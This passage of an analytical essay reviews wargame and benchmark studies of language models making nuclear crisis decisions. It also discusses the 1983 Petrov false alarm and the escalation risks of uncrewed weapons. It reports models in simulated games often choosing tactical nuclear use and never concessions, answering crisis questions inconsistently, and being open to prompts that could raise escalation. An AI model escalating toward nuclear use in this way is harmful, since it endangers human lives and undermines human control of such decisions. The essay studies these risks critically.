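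Elbaum and Panter replayed the peaceful scenario ten times per variant, using one small model with little safety training. Making the model's output less random cut its average escalation score by 48 per cent. Telling it to write down de-escalation strategies before acting cut the score by 57 per cent and reduced nuclear actions from about six across the ten games to none. They conclude that calls to restrict such models in national security are premature. Their result is encouraging, but if one sentence in the instructions can halve escalation, another might increase it, and an army cannot control the instructions its enemy writes.

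In *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne (2026) of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. Each turn, both sides chose simultaneously from 30 actions. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. GPT-5.2 used them in every game with a deadline, but in only 17 per cent of its games without one. No model chose any of the eight concessions among the available actions.

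Payne's program occasionally replaced a chosen action with a harsher one and disclosed the accident only to the affected side. Such accidents caused both of GPT-5.2's all-out nuclear wars, although the actions it had chosen were already extreme: a final nuclear warning in one game and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other. Gemini itself chose all-out nuclear war once, by the fourth turn.

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, asked eight models separate questions instead of having them play games. They collected 380,560 answers on 151 scenarios, about half of which were crises that could escalate. In answers about those crises, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use 8 to 23 per cent of the time, depending on the model. Every model chose nuclear use itself in less than 2 per cent of them.

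That looks far more restrained than Payne's result, partly because a game gives a model many chances. A 2 per cent chance per turn would add up to about 28 per cent over 16 turns, roughly the length of Payne's average game. The rest of the difference may come from opponents who retaliated, from the deadlines, or from the rule that every game had a winner, which made a concession look like a step towards losing. The two studies also used mostly different models.

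The models were also inconsistent. Jensen and colleagues asked each question five times, with the options in random order. All five answers to a crisis question agreed only 43 per cent of the time. For 24 per cent of the crisis questions, the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. When the researchers added "None of the above" to a sample of these questions, the models chose it in 12 of 64 answers. The original options did not include asking for more information, the same omission that led the invented munition to attack the captured launcher.

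None of these studies tested a weapon in use. The language models worked from written scenarios, without faulty sensors or jammed radios, and no army had configured them for its own use. A munition's image classifier has no information about a crisis, so we can't predict whether the munition would strike a lorry from how a language model handles nuclear threats. Jensen and colleagues also had no human answers to compare with the models' answers, so their percentages can't show whether generals would be more careful.

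The studies are more relevant to software that advises leaders. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that people will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Advice can still affect what those people do, and even cautious advice can carry risks. The National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct AI vs. Human Decisionmaking in a Simulated Taiwan Strait Conflict* (2024) describes a game in which the China team backed down against a human-led national security council. The China team attacked the Kinmen and Matsu islands when it faced a council run by AI, which had signalled that it wanted to minimise confrontation. Americans played China, so real Chinese leaders might have read the signals differently.

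### The false alarm of 1983

On 26 September 1983 Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at a Soviet early-warning centre near Moscow. Its satellite system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more, and gave the warning its highest reliability rating. Petrov told his superiors it was a false alarm. He later explained that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles, that he distrusted the new system, and that ground radars hadn't confirmed the launches. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had triggered the alarm.

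A machine in Petrov's place would have reported an attack if its rule was to report any warning with a high reliability rating. A rule to wait for radar confirmation would have prevented the false report, but in a real attack the wait would have taken up several minutes of a missile flight lasting about half an hour. A rule to ignore fewer than 50 missiles would also have worked, but an enemy who learned of it could have sent 49. A programmer could have written any of these rules, but only by thinking of the situation beforehand. Petrov could use what he knew about how a nuclear war would probably begin, even though nobody had made it a rule.

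A better program could weigh the odds as he did. Suppose a real attack comes on one night in 100,000 and a false alarm on one night in 1,000. The odds that an alarm is real are then 1 to 100. If only one real attack in 100 would begin with five missiles, but half of all false alarms would show five, the odds fall to 1 to 5,000. Someone still has to choose these numbers in advance. A Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier, and an engineer who thought war was close might have set the odds of a real attack much higher.

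The case doesn't prove that people are reliable. Petrov told the BBC that it was lucky he had been on shift that night. Even if he had reported an attack, his superiors would still have had to decide whether to launch Soviet missiles. The danger would have been far greater if a machine had made that decision by matching the report to a preset response.

### Does losing a drone provoke less than losing a crew?

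Supporters of uncrewed weapons argue that machines can make a crisis easier to contain. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American surveillance drone near the Strait of Hormuz. President Trump called off a strike on Iran, saying that the expected 150 deaths would not be proportionate to the loss of an unmanned drone. In *Wargame of Drones* (2022), Erik Lin-Greenberg found that national security professionals responded with more restraint to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft.

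States can also keep machines out of the decision to open fire. The Belfer Center at Harvard thinks the United States is unlikely to use fully autonomous weapons against a Chinese blockade of Taiwan, because senior officials would worry about escalation and about models whose reasoning they can't inspect. Such restraint is fairly easy with drone boats, which, like Arkin's robot at the checkpoint, can wait without risking anyone aboard. A crewed ship would endanger its crew by waiting when a missile is coming, but its gun fires at the missile, which usually has nobody aboard.

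Critics reply that war becomes more likely when no crews are at risk, because a government will more readily send armed drones into a disputed strait and its rival will more readily shoot them down. In RAND's game, attacks on an uncrewed ship and uncrewed aircraft led to the sinking of a crewed submarine. RAND also suggests that crewed systems may deter an enemy better than uncrewed ones.

Losing a drone may be less likely to start a war than losing a crew, but using drones may also lead to more shootdowns. If losing a drone is a tenth as likely to start a war, replacing crews with drones makes war less likely only when shootdowns increase less than tenfold. Nobody has good figures for how much less likely a drone loss is to start a war or how many more shootdowns there would be.

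The critics' point applies to all uncrewed weapons, since a remotely piloted drone also keeps its pilot out of danger. Autonomy adds to the problem by letting an army put far more drones on patrol than it has pilots, which could lead to many more incidents. It can also remove the delay that allowed restraint in 2019. Trump had most of a day between the loss of the drone and the planned strike. If other American drones had automatically fired back at the Iranian missile battery, they might have killed its crew before he had met his advisers.
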